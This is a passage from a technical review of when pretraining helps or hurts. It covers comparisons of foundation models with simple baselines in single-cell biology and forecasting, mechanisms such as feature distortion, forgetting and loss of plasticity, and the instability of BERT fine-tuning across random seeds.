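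The ten best sets of embeddings all came from prior knowledge about genes, such as databases of protein interactions and written descriptions. Transformers pretrained on cells ranked lower, although scGPT clearly beat a simple linear summary of the data. Fine-tuning improved a small cell transformer under one setup and made it worse under another, which Cole and colleagues attribute to the small size of perturbation datasets. The general claim that pretrained models cannot beat simple baselines on this task therefore no longer holds, but the advantage depends heavily on what the model was pretrained on. The review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* says of the dispute that "the jury is still out".

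### Grouping cells without fine-tuning

In *Zero-shot evaluation reveals limitations of single-cell foundation models*, Kedzierska, Crawford and colleagues (2025) used two pretrained transformers, Geneformer and scGPT, without fine-tuning to group cells by type in five datasets. Keeping only the 2,000 genes whose activity varied most gave better groupings than either model on every overall measure. Two established methods, scVI and Harmony, also usually did better than the transformers, but the researchers had trained those methods on the target data.

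The three pretrained versions of scGPT had higher median scores than a version with random weights, so pretraining helped, but scGPT still did worse than a list of genes. In the equation above, the first bracket was negative and the second was larger. The version pretrained on 10.3 million blood and bone marrow cells slightly outscored the one pretrained on 33 million cells of many kinds, even on other tissues, so more data of the same sort may not close the gap.

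Model size does not determine whether a simpler model wins either. *Scaling and quantization of large-scale foundation model enables resource-efficient predictions* reports that a much larger, 316-million-weight Geneformer beat fully fine-tuned alternatives on all four tasks without being fine-tuned itself. Those tasks concerned genes, such as which ones a particular protein controls, so the result does not overturn the finding about grouping cells. In *Simple models outperform single-cell foundation models on downstream benchmarks*, Souza and Mehta (2026) tested the same Geneformer on transferring cell-type labels between species. They report that simple methods on carefully normalised gene activity matched or beat the pretrained models on several benchmarks, including tests on organisms absent from the training data.

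*GeneICL* (2026) describes a transformer with only 4.2 million weights, pretrained directly on prediction tasks, that outperformed larger pretrained models on data from whole tissue samples. The paper concludes that the pretraining objective limits current models more than their size does.

### New cell lines and familiar donors

Whether the simpler model wins can depend on distribution shift. In *How Far Can Linear Go?*, Sharma and Zelezniak (2026) studied the reverse problem of identifying the altered gene from the state of the cell. They compared a linear method with ExPert, a neural network that learns from many perturbation experiments. The table gives the share of genes that each method placed among its top 10 guesses out of 1,157.

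| Test data | Number of tests | ExPert | Linear method |
|---|---|---|---|
| New cell line | 10 | 0.426 | 0.539 |
| New donor | 12 | 0.258 | 0.381 |
| Known donor, new condition | 12 | 0.752 | 0.442 |

The neural network won by a wide margin when its training data included cells from the same donor and lost otherwise. The published benchmark averages the three rows, which gives the network a small lead (0.482 against 0.449) and hides the reversal. ExPert was trained on the experiments themselves, so its losses are not evidence against pretraining on a general corpus.

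The linear model beat most rivals at predicting responses in new cell lines but tied with TabICL, a transformer pretrained for tabular data. On four cell lines, the linear model's correlation was 0.47 and TabICL's was 0.48. On a harder pair, they were 0.25 and 0.24. TabICL also had six sets of outside information about genes, which the linear model lacked.

### Forecasting

Simpler alternatives to transformers in forecasting include the seasonal naive method, which repeats the last cycle, and exponential smoothing, which averages past values and gives older ones less weight. ARIMA predicts from a weighted sum of recent values and recent errors. Boosted trees, such as XGBoost, add up the predictions of many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of the trees before it.

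Jerome and Simon (2026), in *When Do Foundation Models Pay Off?*, compared these four simple methods with six pretrained forecasters on 30 datasets. The pretrained models forecast without fine-tuning, while the simple methods trained on between 2% and 100% of the training data. On 16 datasets, the best pretrained model beat all four simple methods at every training size. On six, a simple method overtook it with 5% of the data or less. On the remaining eight, a simple method needed at least 20% to do so, and on two of those the pretrained models were ahead again with all the training data.

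These counts compare the best of four simple methods with the best of six pretrained models, both chosen with hindsight. Each simple method was best on between 6 and 11 datasets, so a forecaster who had to pick one in advance would do worse.

Jerome and Simon fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. It rarely helped, and on short series it worsened results by up to 52%. Full fine-tuning was so unstable that they left it out of their main tables. Fine-tuned forecasters would have lost to ARIMA more often because of the fine-tuning.

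Public benchmarks may also favour pretrained models, which could have already seen the test series. Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory (2026), in *Foundation or Formula?*, cite a count in which only about 6% of 401 evaluation datasets had never appeared in any model's pretraining corpus. They avoided the problem by generating 7,200 new series from nine known processes. They then compared 12-step forecasts from classical methods with those from TimesFM-3, a transformer with 330 million weights that Google released in August 2026.

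Neither TimesFM-3 nor the classical methods were consistently more accurate. On series from a seasonal ARIMA process with at least four cycles of history, automatic ARIMA was 21% to 24% more accurate than TimesFM-3. The data came from the kind of model ARIMA fits, and the researchers gave it the season length, which TimesFM-3 had to infer. With only two cycles of history, the automatic software fell back on non-seasonal models and did badly. TimesFM-3's error was never more than 1.31 times that of the best method, while every classical method had at least 2.2 times the best method's error in some setting. That advantage held only for short forecasts. On 101 economic series observed after the pretraining data ended, TimesFM-3 and the classical methods did not differ significantly in accuracy.

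For a forecaster used without fine-tuning, the from-scratch control is an untrained network, whose forecasts would be noise. Pretraining therefore helped TimesFM-3 even where ARIMA won, and ARIMA's margin measures the value of knowing the right equation. *Foundations without Fundamentals* (2026) gives a similar example in which three pretrained forecasters, Chronos-2, Moirai and Toto, extrapolated simple exponential growth poorly, although a classical method can fit it almost perfectly.

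Cruder baselines are no longer competitive, at least for short forecasts. In *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026), all six pretrained models beat the naive, drift and straight-line methods on these forecasts in each of eight groups of series. TimesFM-3's error was 51% to 70% of the seasonal naive method's.

### The infant-cry audit

*How Far Do Foundation Models Transfer to Infant Signals?* (Wu, 2026) found significant negative transfer in 18 of 30 transfers between collections of infant cry recordings, after a correction for multiple tests (the abstract gives 17). Wu compared five sets of features. Four came from frozen audio transformers, two pretrained on speech and two on general sounds, and the fifth consisted of 252 hand-made features describing pitch, loudness and the sound spectrum. For each set, Wu trained a simple classifier on one collection to tell cries of pain or discomfort from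 everything else, then tested it on another. Three collections give six directions of transfer, which makes 30 transfers across the five sets.

The reference score came from the same classifier on the same features, trained on the target collection. The study therefore compares a classifier that had no target labels with one that had them, whereas both sides of Wang and colleagues' negative transfer gap have the target data. The study included no audio transformer trained from scratch, so the count of 18 reflects the performance lost in moving between collections and does not measure the effect of pretraining.

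The hand-made features, which were not pretrained, support that reading. Moving between collections cut their average score by 27%, compared with 19% to 35% for the four transformers. The collections differ in recording quality and labelling. Before Wu removed duplicates, 349 groups of identical recordings had different labels in different collections, and most of the disagreements were about whether the baby was hungry.

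The same study also includes comparisons closer to Wang and colleagues' definition. When Wu pooled two collections under one consistent set of labels, the classifier beat one trained on the target collection alone in all four cases. For one transformer, CLAP, the score on the larger collection rose from 0.829 to 0.911 (1 is perfect). When Wu pooled them with the original labels, the conflicts between those labels caused negative transfer, and CLAP's score on the smaller collection fell from 0.508 to 0.435.

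Hand-made features also did well within a single collection. On the hardest collection, which has 457 crowdsourced clips, boosted trees using these features scored 0.271 at identifying the baby's need. That beat two of the four transformers (0.205 and 0.219) and nearly matched a third (0.273), but the speech model wav2vec2 scored 0.318. Because there were so few clips and all the scores were low, the weak transformer results probably have more to do with too little usable data than with pretraining.

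On the larger collection, the fine-tuning recipe alone could determine whether wav2vec2 matched a simpler model. A plain classifier on the hand-made features scored 0.816. Wu fine-tuned all of wav2vec2's weights on the same 541 training clips and got 0.703, 0.273 and 0.385 from three seeds, on average 0.36 below the classifier. Freezing the early layers and cutting the learning rate tenfold raised the average to 0.822 in the main results and 0.792 in an appendix.

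## How can pretraining on different data do harm?

Fine-tuning can distort good pretrained features or erase general knowledge. Either can leave a model worse than one whose pretrained weights stay frozen, but usually not worse than one trained from scratch. Three other problems can, at least in principle, leave a model worse than one trained from scratch: features that encode associations false for the target, a tokeniser built for other text, and pretrained weights that are a poor starting point for training. The direct experimental evidence is strongest for the last of these.

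### Feature distortion

The new output layer, or head, starts from random or zero weights, so its first predictions are poor. Fine-tuning corrects them by changing the head and the layers beneath it together, which can damage those layers if they were already good. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) called this damage feature distortion in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*.

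A model with three weights is enough to show the effect. Its prediction is

$$\hat{y} = v\,(b_1x_1 + b_2x_2)$$

where $b_1$ and $b_2$ are the pretrained features and $v$ is the head. Suppose that pretraining got the features exactly right, with $b_1 = b_2 = 1$, and that the correct head is $v = 1$, so the right answer is always $x_1 + x_2$. Suppose also that $x_2 = 0$ in every training example.

Linear probing keeps $b_1$ and $b_2$ fixed and fits only $v$ to the training data. This gives $v = 1$, and the predictions are correct everywhere, including at inputs where $x_2$ is not zero.

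Full fine-tuning starts from $v = 0$ and may change all three weights. Under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with vanishingly small steps, and with $x_1^2$ averaging 1, the weights move as follows:

$$\frac{dv}{dt} = -2b_1(vb_1 - 1), \qquad \frac{db_1}{dt} = -2v(vb_1 - 1), \qquad \frac{db_2}{dt} = 0$$

The weight $b_2$ never changes because $x_2$ is always zero in training. Multiplying the first equation by $v$ and the second by $b_1$ makes their right-hand sides equal, so $v^2$ and $b_1^2$ grow at the same rate and $v^2 - b_1^2$ keeps its starting value of $-1$. Training ends when the model fits the data, at $vb_1 = 1$. Substituting $b_1 = 1/v$ gives $v^4 + v^2 - 1 = 0$, so $v \approx 0.786$ and $b_1 \approx 1.272$.

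The fine-tuned model fits every training example, but at $x = (0,1)$ it predicts 0.786 instead of 1. Fine-tuning put part of the correction into $b_1$, so $v$ stopped short of 1, and $b_2$ did not grow to compensate. Stopping early would not help, because the prediction at this point equals $v$, which rises from 0 and never exceeds 0.786.

Kumar and colleagues proved a general version for two-layer linear networks. If the pretrained features are perfect and the head starts from random weights, linear probing has no error outside the directions that the training data cover, but fine-tuning has some at every moment of training.

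They then tested ten real distribution shifts in image classification. In one, the networks trained on sketches and were tested on photographs, clip art and paintings of the same objects. In another, the networks trained on satellite images of North America and were tested on images of Africa and Europe. The table gives average accuracy on new images from the source and on images from the target.

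| Method | Source accuracy | Target accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1 | 59.3 |
| Linear probing | 82.9 | 66.2 |
| Probing, then fine-tuning | 85.7 | 68.9 |

Linear probing beat fine-tuning on eight of the ten targets. Most of the average difference comes from three of those eight, where the gaps were 18 to 24 points. Fine-tuning did better on the two targets that other researchers had built as close copies of the source data.

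Two further measurements support the distortion explanation. On one dataset of animal photographs, fine-tuning moved the network's internal features further for source images (an average distance of 0.0188) than for target images (0.0167), as the theory predicts, though the difference is small. And when Kumar and colleagues chose the learning rate and stopping point for fine-tuning using labelled target images, which a developer would not normally have, fine-tuning still reached only 61.3%, against 67.1% for probing.

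The theory requires good pretrained features. Changing only the pretrained values in the three-weight model shows why. The table gives the prediction at $x = (0,1)$, where the right answer is 1.

| Pretrained $b_1$, $b_2$ | Linear probing | Fine-tuning from $v = 0$ | Probing, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 (correct) | 1 | 0.79 | 1 |
| 0.5, 1 (one feature too weak) | 2 | 0.94 | 2 |
| 1, −1 (one feature has the wrong sign) | −1 | −0.79 | −1 |

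When the first feature is too weak, probing compensates by doubling the head, which also doubles the prediction for the second feature. Fine-tuning can repair the weak feature directly and does much better. Kumar and colleagues found the same reversal with a worse pretrained network, which scored 10 points lower on ImageNet. Fine-tuning it gave 71% accuracy on target images, and probing gave 66%.

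Training from scratch does badly in this example. If all the weights start near zero, $v$ and $b_1$ both grow to about 1, but $b_2$ stays near zero and so does the prediction at $(0,1)$. The distorted model predicts 0.79 there, which is much better. Kumar and colleagues also report that probing and fine-tuning both beat training from scratch in their experiments, so distortion is a reason to prefer frozen features, not to discard pretraining.

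### Probing first and fine-tuning second

Kumar and colleagues proposed training the head alone until it fits, and only then training the whole network. In the three-weight example with correct features, the first step sets $v$ to 1, so the error is already zero and fine-tuning changes nothing. In the image experiments, this two-step method matched or beat full fine-tuning on all ten targets, and on the animal photographs it moved the features about 20 times less.

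It did not always beat ordinary fine-tuning on the source data. On the satellite images it scored 51.8% against 56.5%, possibly because the pretrained features suited those images poorly. The second row of the example has the same problem. Once probing has fitted the training data with a weak feature, no training error remains to correct the feature.

Later work is less favourable to probing before full training. *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) reports that probing first only delays the distortion. In the networks it analyses, which include a simple nonlinearity, probing does not find the ideal head even with unlimited data. The head therefore keeps adjusting once full training begins, and this changes the features with it. In its experiments, the distortion was about as large as under ordinary fine-tuning and worsened test performance.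 *Exploiting Layer Normalization Fine-tuning in Visual Transformer Foundation Models for Classification* (2025) reports that training the full model often hurts when labelled target data are scarce, even after probing.

The alternative in the 2026 analysis is to train the inner layers at a lower learning rate than the head throughout training. In the three-weight model, letting $b_1$ learn at a tenth of the head's rate changes the conserved quantity to $0.1v^2 - b_1^2$. The prediction at $(0,1)$ then improves from 0.79 to 0.96 with correct features, but worsens from 0.94 to 1.47 with the weak feature. Slower learning in the inner layers preserves both good and bad features, so the best setting depends on how well pretraining suits the target.

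*EEG Foundation Models Need Channel Adaptation, but Fixed Channel Mappings Often Suffice* (2026) compares full fine-tuning with frozen features for models of brain recordings. Fine-tuning did worse in 28 of 109 conditions, and its effect varied by model. It lowered EEGPT's performance in 19 of 24 conditions, by 5.1 points on average, but raised CBraMod's in 19 of 25, by 5.9 points on average.

EEGPT's largest drops came where it used no external adapter to map one arrangement of electrodes to another, so such an adapter could not have caused them. On one dataset its score fell from 53.6 to 34.0. The study attributes the losses to feature distortion, but this is an inference because it did not test probing first or any other remedy.

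### Forgetting general knowledge

Feature distortion affects how well a model does the same task on unfamiliar inputs. Fine-tuning can also damage a model's ability to do other tasks, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. A language model that learns to hold polite conversations may get worse at school science questions, because training on the conversations does nothing to preserve that knowledge.

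The learning rate affects how much a model forgets. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, fine-tuned four language models with about 1 billion weights each on Anthropic-HH, a collection of conversations for training helpful and harmless assistants. They compared the runs at equal training loss, so the models had fitted the conversations equally well. All the models lost some general ability across six tests, and those trained at higher learning rates lost more.

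Rofin and colleagues explain this by measuring how far each update rotated the model's internal representations. The rotation grew roughly in proportion to step size, while the improvement on the conversations grew more slowly. A few large steps therefore cause more rotation than many small ones for the same improvement. They recommend the smallest learning rate that does not compromise performance on the fine-tuning task. They cannot identify that rate from their own experiments, because they tracked training loss and did not test how well the models conversed.

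Some parts of the training data do more damage than others. Ordinary fine-tuning pushes a model to reproduce every token of the example answers, including tokens that the pretrained model found very unlikely. *PriFT* (Wang, Salzmann and colleagues, 2026) reduces the influence of those tokens by weighting each token by the probability that the original model gave it. The method was tested by fine-tuning LLaMA-2, with 7 billion parameters, on 10,000 medical exam questions. Average accuracy on three medical tests was 31.40% before fine-tuning, 33.37% after ordinary fine-tuning, and 35.81% after fine-tuning with weighted tokens. The token weights had to come from the original model, because a copy already fine-tuned on as few as 2,000 examples gave markedly worse ones.

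This method gives less weight to words the model finds unlikely, but those may be the words it most needs when adapting to a new domain. The researchers acknowledge this and offer a second version, which weights each token by its rank among the model's guesses and is less biased towards easy words.

Another approach brings the pretraining task into fine-tuning. Patil, Lobacheva and colleagues (2026), in *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift*, start fine-tuning on the old objective and move gradually to the new one:

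$$J_\alpha = (1-\alpha)J_{\text{old}} + \alpha J_{\text{new}}$$

The weight $\alpha$ rises steadily from 0 to 1 over the first part of training, after which fine-tuning proceeds as usual. The test used a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet and adapted to one style of image at a time, such as sketches. Ordinary fine-tuning quickly destroyed the model's accuracy on ImageNet. The gradual switch preserved much of that accuracy and slightly improved accuracy on the new images, so some of what ordinary fine-tuning erased was useful for the new task.

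The method needs the pretraining data or a substitute, which developers who download a finished model may not have. Some losses of general ability also don't matter to developers. For example, a shop that uses a model to classify kettle reviews is not harmed if the model gets worse at science questions. Forgetting can cancel the advantage of pretraining, but it does not by itself make a model worse than a control trained from scratch, which never had that general knowledge.

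### Features that encode the wrong associations

Pretraining teaches a model what is typical of its corpus. Du, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial and Domain-Aware BERT for Cross-Domain Sentiment Analysis*, illustrate how this can be a problem with the sentence "The ___ is bright". After training on Wikipedia, BERT may learn to fill the gap with "sun", but in a laptop review the missing word is more likely to be "screen". They did not measure how BERT fills the gap.

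Du and colleagues' experiments give a rough idea of how much such associations lower accuracy. They classified Amazon reviews as favourable or unfavourable, training on one of four product categories and testing on another. Across the 12 pairs of categories, BERT fine-tuned on reviews from the training category averaged 88.25%. When they first gave BERT more masked-word training on unlabelled reviews from the test category, the average rose to 89.37%, with a gain in every pair. The extra training also taught BERT to recognise whether two sentences came from the same product category, so the wrong associations may account for less than the full 1.1 points. The best earlier system without BERT averaged 85.90%, so pretraining still helped more than it hurt, despite any wrong associations BERT learned from Wikipedia.

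In principle, though, wrong associations can make a pretrained model do worse than its from-scratch control. In the last row of the three-weight example, pretraining has given $b_2$ the wrong sign, and because the training examples never involve $x_2$, training on them doesn't correct it. The right answer is 1. Probing predicts −1 and fine-tuning predicts −0.79, while a model trained from scratch, which learned nothing about $x_2$, comes closest with about 0.

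Pretraining does this harm only when it misleads the model and the labelled data fail to correct the mistake. An uninformative feature would do little harm. Source data from a different domain will often fail to correct such mistakes. For example, a model has few chances to learn what "bright" means for a screen from labelled book reviews, and would have many more with a few hundred labelled laptop reviews.

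### A tokeniser that splits the target's words

A pretrained language model's tokeniser cuts text into pieces from a fixed vocabulary. BERT's vocabulary has about 30,000 pieces, chosen to suit general text. A common word gets its own piece, with a vector learned from thousands of examples, while a rare word is split into several pieces. BERT's tokeniser might keep "kettle" whole but split "descaler" into "des", "cale" and "r", whose vectors mostly reflect their use in unrelated words.

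Splitting specialist terms into fragments can hurt in two ways. First, the model has to assemble a term's meaning from a combination of fragments that it may have seen rarely or never in pretraining. Second, the fragments make the input longer, and BERT reads at most 512 tokens at a time. A 400-word document fits at 1.2 tokens per word, but at 1.6 it comes to 640 tokens, and the model never sees the last fifth.

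Fine-tuning can adjust the fragments' vectors, but it does not normally change the vocabulary. The usual from-scratch control does not reveal this problem either, because it generally keeps the same tokeniser and so has the same fragments. A network trained from scratch with a vocabulary fitted to the target could beat the pretrained model for this reason, but the two would differ in both weights and tokeniser. Separating these effects means pretraining the same model twice on the same corpus with different vocabularies, which takes a lot of compute. The tokeniser is therefore a plausible cause of harm, but ordinary comparisons of pretrained models cannot isolate its effect.

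### A starting point that is hard to move

Pretrained weights can make a network generalise worse even when the earlier data came from the same source as the new data. In *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, Ash and Adams (2019) trained an 18-layer convolutional network on half of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, until it fitted that half, and then continued training it on the full set. It generalised worse than a network trained on the full set from random weights.

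Both networks fit the training images perfectly. On new images, the network given early training scored 51.7%, while the one trained from scratch scored 56.2%. With Adam, a training algorithm that adapts the step size for each weight, the scores were 74.4% and 78.0%. The early training did little or no damage to logistic regression, which has no hidden layers and a single best solution. Deep networks have many solutions that fit the training data, and the early training seems to steer them towards one that generalises less well.

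A few passes over the first half of the data were enough to cause the damage. Some combinations of learning rate and batch size closed the gap, but those runs took as long as training from scratch. Their final weights bore little relation to their starting weights, so the network had recovered by losing what it had learned.

Ash and Adams trace the problem partly to an imbalance between old and new examples. A network that already fits the old images gets almost no error signal from them, so the new images dominate the first updates. Their remedy, which they call shrink and perturb, changes every weight $\theta$ before the new training begins:

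$$\theta \leftarrow \lambda\theta + \text{noise}, \qquad 0 < \lambda < 1$$

Shrinking the weights makes the network less confident but largely preserves which answer it ranks highest, so familiar examples produce an error signal again. In the experiments, this closed the gap and was still faster than training from scratch.

They also pretrained on one image dataset and continued on a different one, which is close to ordinary transfer learning. Pretraining often helped when the second dataset was small, but training from scratch often did better once that dataset was large enough. When the two datasets were very different, training from scratch sometimes did better at every size. With shrink and perturb, the pretrained network did at least as well as the better of ordinary pretraining and training from scratch.

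These experiments used no data augmentation and no learning-rate schedule, so the networks scored well below what they normally reach on CIFAR-10. Later studies still found the effect. *Same accuracy, twice as fast* (2025) reports that a network that continued training on a larger share of CIFAR-100 trained more slowly and was less accurate than one retrained from scratch, and that shrink and perturb reversed both results. *Slow and Steady Wins the Race* (2024) reports that augmentation narrowed the gap but did not close it. But the benefit of shrinking may depend on the data. *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cites work in which other forms of regularisation worked as well as shrinking unless the training labels contained errors.

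Loss of plasticity is a network's declining ability to learn from new data. The network may become unable to fit the new training data, or it may fit them but generalise worse. *Slow and Steady Wins the Race* reports that modern networks generally avoid the first problem when they continue from earlier training, but not the second.

Long sequences of tasks are harder. Patil and colleagues trained networks on 100 versions of CIFAR-10 in a row, each with its pixels rearranged or its labels shuffled. Networks that switched abruptly between versions fit even the training images worse than networks that switched gradually, and the differences in test accuracy widened on later tasks.

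Pretraining can also hurt in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error. Patil and colleagues cite several studies in which agents pretrained on recorded behaviour and then fine-tuned by trial and error did worse than agents trained only by trial and error. The recordings can teach the agent habits that limit it later. In one of Patil and colleagues' own maze tasks, however, agents without pretraining scored zero on average because they never reached the goal.

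The benefit of starting from a trained model can also be temporary. *When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?* (Mallik, Janowski and colleagues, 2026) compares larger language models built from smaller trained ones with models of the same size trained from scratch. Doubling the number of weights gave the most reliable speed-up. With much larger increases, training from scratch was at least as efficient. The advantage shrank as the training budget grew, and the same happened with object detectors and molecular models.

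A poor starting point may also explain why LUNA, the EEG model, performed clearly worse than its from-scratch control, since the clear gap appeared only after fine-tuning changed its weights. Shrinking the pretrained weights before fine-tuning would be one way to test this.

### Overtrained language models

More pretraining might make a model's weights harder to adapt. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, tested this on OLMo-1B, an open language model with 1 billion weights and public snapshots from throughout pretraining. Before fine-tuning, later snapshots were always better. After fine-tuning on Anthropic-HH, the final snapshot, pretrained on 3 trillion tokens, scored up to 3% lower at following instructions than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2% lower on reasoning and knowledge tests. The final snapshot then performed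 no better than a model pretrained on half as many tokens. Springer and colleagues call this effect catastrophic overtraining.

They think longer pretraining makes a model more fragile. To test this, they pretrained small models, with 15 million to 90 million weights, on 4 billion to 128 billion tokens, then added random noise to the weights. The same amount of noise did more damage to models with more pretraining. As pretraining got longer, performance after adding noise first improved and then got worse. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate had the same effect.

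A simple model shows how this can happen. Springer and colleagues analysed a two-layer linear network that learns features one at a time, strongest first. Learning a feature of strength $\sigma_n$ removes $\sigma_n^2$ from the error. But noise with variance $\gamma^2$ in the weights passes through every learned feature, and the new one lets in an extra error of about $2d\gamma^2\sigma_n$, where $d$ is the width of the network. Once the noise is there, learning the feature changes the error by at least

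$$(2d\gamma^2 - \sigma_n)\,\sigma_n$$

If $2d\gamma^2$ is 0.5, a feature of strength 2 lowers the error by up to 3, and a feature of strength 0.4 raises it by at least 0.04. The strong features that the network learns early reduce the error despite the noise, but the weak ones it learns late add more error through fragility than they remove.

In real models, lowering the fine-tuning learning rate can limit the damage, though it sometimes worsens performance on the task. The effect also did not appear in a 7-billion-weight OLMo model pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens. A larger model may need more tokens before the effect appears, but Springer and colleagues did not establish this.

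Rofin and colleagues reproduced the growing fragility but offered a different cause. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of pretraining, which lets the model settle into a "sharp" region, where small changes to the weights have large effects. In two models whose learning rate stayed constant for most of pretraining, sharpness stayed level until the rate began to fall, then rose steeply. In one of them, SmolLM3, forgetting during fine-tuning jumped at the same point.

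This evidence is correlational, as Rofin and colleagues acknowledge, and most of their models had only 1 to 3 billion weights. It also does not fully replace the original explanation, because Springer and colleagues' small models all finished pretraining with a learning rate of zero, and those trained on more tokens were still more fragile. But the longer runs also spent more steps at low learning rates, so the two causes are hard to separate. If Rofin and colleagues are right, developers could avoid much of the problem without pretraining less. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports better fine-tuned models when the learning rate was not lowered late in pretraining.

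The way fine-tuning begins matters too. Patil and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo-1B snapshots on two instruction datasets and saw the same decline with longer pretraining. When they moved gradually from pretraining text to instructions, or mixed in some pretraining text throughout, performance held steady or improved as pretraining lengthened. On one dataset, the final snapshot gave the best result, though it should have been the most overtrained.

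More pretraining can also make fine-tuning more sensitive to small disturbances. *The Butterfly Effect* (2025) reports this for OLMo and for MultiBERT, a set of BERT models trained with different seeds, although longer pretraining made small vision models more stable.

None of these experiments shows that overtraining makes a language model worse than one trained from scratch. They compare snapshots of the same pretrained model, and performance drops by only a few per cent. The smallest Qwen model in Hassid and colleagues' experiments was pretrained on six times as many tokens as OLMo-1B, with only about 1.5 times as many weights, and it still clearly outperformed the same model trained from scratch.

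## Why do repeated fine-tuning runs give different results?

Each fine-tuning run starts from a different random output layer and processes the examples in a different random order. In an unstable setup, these small differences can determine whether the model learns the task at all. With the larger BERT, most failures to learn came from overly large weight updates early in training, a problem researchers identified and largely fixed in 2020. The performance of successful runs still varies a little on data like the training data, and it can vary enormously on data from another distribution.

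### What the seed controls

Every run starts from the same pretrained weights, but the seed determines the output layer's starting weights, the order of the examples, and which signals dropout switches off at each step. Dropout is a common guard against overfitting, and in BERT it switches off 10% of signals.

Fine-tuning runs can give different results even when they use the same random seed. *AQLoRA* (2026), which tests a memory-saving form of LoRA, reports a standard deviation of 0.24 points across three runs of a small language model with the same seed, and 0.25 across six runs with different seeds. The same-seed runs varied only because the training code did not force the graphics processor to do its arithmetic in the same order each time.

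Pretraining also depends on a random seed. Van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein (2025), in *PolyPythias*, pretrained five sizes of small language model with ten seeds each and found that training was mostly consistent across seeds, with some outliers. Fine-tuning studies usually start every run from the same pretrained model, so they don't measure the variation that comes from the pretraining seed.

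### The same recipe 2,100 times

Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020), in *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, fine-tuned the larger BERT 2,100 times on four GLUE tasks, changing only the random seeds. They used separate seeds for the output layer's initial weights and the order of the training data, and ran every combination. This gave 625 runs on each of three small tasks: RTE, MRPC (whether two sentences are paraphrases) and CoLA (whether a sentence is grammatical). The other 225 runs were on SST, which has 67,000 labelled excerpts from film reviews.

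The output layer has only 2,048 of BERT's 340 million weights, but its starting values affected accuracy about as much as the order of the training data did. On RTE, the standard deviation in accuracy was 6.7 points when only the output layer's starting values varied, 6.6 when only the data order varied, and 6.9 when both did. On SST, the standard deviation was 0.28 points. On the three small tasks, some runs did no better than always giving the most common answer.

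The best of the 625 RTE runs scored 77.3%, compared with about 70% in earlier papers that used the same model. Part of that gain is luck, because the validation set had only 277 examples, which gives a score near 70% a standard error of 2.8 points.

Failing runs were often recognizable early, so Dodge and colleagues proposed starting many runs and stopping the worst. With a budget of 20 full runs on MRPC, the best plan was to start 41, train each for 30% of the schedule, and finish only the 11 most promising. This gave small but fairly consistent gains over finishing every run, though it only reduces the compute needed to find a good run and does not make training more stable.

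### Runs that learn nothing

Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow (2020), in *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT*, asked why some runs fail. They counted a run as failed if it scored no better than always giving the most common answer, and they used the standard recipe for the larger BERT of three passes over the data in batches of 16.

On a two-way task, a model that gives each answer a probability of one half has a training loss of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. The failed RTE runs stayed near that value throughout training, so they had not learned even the training examples. This rules out overfitting and suggests the optimiser was the cause.

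The researchers then tracked the gradient in each layer, which determines how far a training step moves each weight. The gradients in the lower layers started small in both the failed run and the successful run they examined. In the successful run they began to grow after about 70 steps, and by the end they were nearly a hundred times larger than in the failed run. In the failed run only the top layers still had sizeable gradients, so those layers kept changing while the rest of the network barely changed. Engineers usually prevent vanishing gradients by carefully scaling the random starting weights, but rescaling pretrained weights that way would destroy what they encode.

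### Forgetting and small datasets

Catastrophic forgetting was one of two other popular explanations at the time. Mosbach and colleagues took three failed and three successful RTE runs and measured how well each could still predict hidden words in Wikipedia text. The failed models had become much worse at it, but restoring the pretrained weights in roughly the top 10 of the 24 layers was often enough to recover the ability. The successful models had also forgotten, though far less. A failed run has also learned nothing that could have displaced the old knowledge. Forgetting therefore looks like a symptom of the top layers continuing to change while the lower ones do not.

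The other explanation was a shortage of data. The researchers cut three datasets to 1,000 examples each, and many more runs failed. But three passes over a smaller dataset also mean fewer training steps. When they trained on the same 1,000 examples for as many steps as with the full dataset, the spread in results returned almost to its original size.

They repeated the test on SciTail, a set of science questions from a different domain than BERT's pretraining text. The table gives accuracy over 25 seeds.

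| Training on SciTail | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| All 23,596 examples, 3 passes | 95.1 | 0.4 |
| 1,000 examples, 3 passes | 69.8 | 17.9 |
| 1,000 examples, 71 passes | 87.5 | 0.9 |

With 1,000 examples, accuracy was about 25 points lower after 3 passes through the data but only about 8 points lower after 71. The longer schedule removed nearly all of the instability, so the instability came from too few training steps, not too few examples. A large shift between the pretraining and target data did not by itself make fine-tuning unstable.

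### Oversized early steps

BERT's fine-tuning code used a modified version of the Adam optimiser. Adam keeps running averages of the gradient and of its square, and divides the first by the square root of the second to set the step. Both averages start at zero, so both are too low at first. The average of the squares catches up much more slowly, which makes the early steps too big. The original Adam corrects this by multiplying the learning rate at step $t$ by

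$$\frac{\sqrt{1-0.999^t}}{1-0.9^t}$$

BERT's version left the factor out, and popular software libraries copied it.

The recipe included warm-up, which raises the learning rate gradually from zero over the first 10% of steps, but this was not enough on RTE. Three passes over 2,491 examples take 468 steps, so warm-up ends at step 47. The correction factor is 0.22 at that point, so the uncorrected updates were 4.6 times too large just as the learning rate peaked. They were still 1.6 times too large at the end of training.

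Longer training helps for a related reason. With twenty passes over the data, the warm-up lasts 312 steps, and by its end the uncorrected updates are only 1.9 times too large. A longer run also has more time to recover from a bad start.

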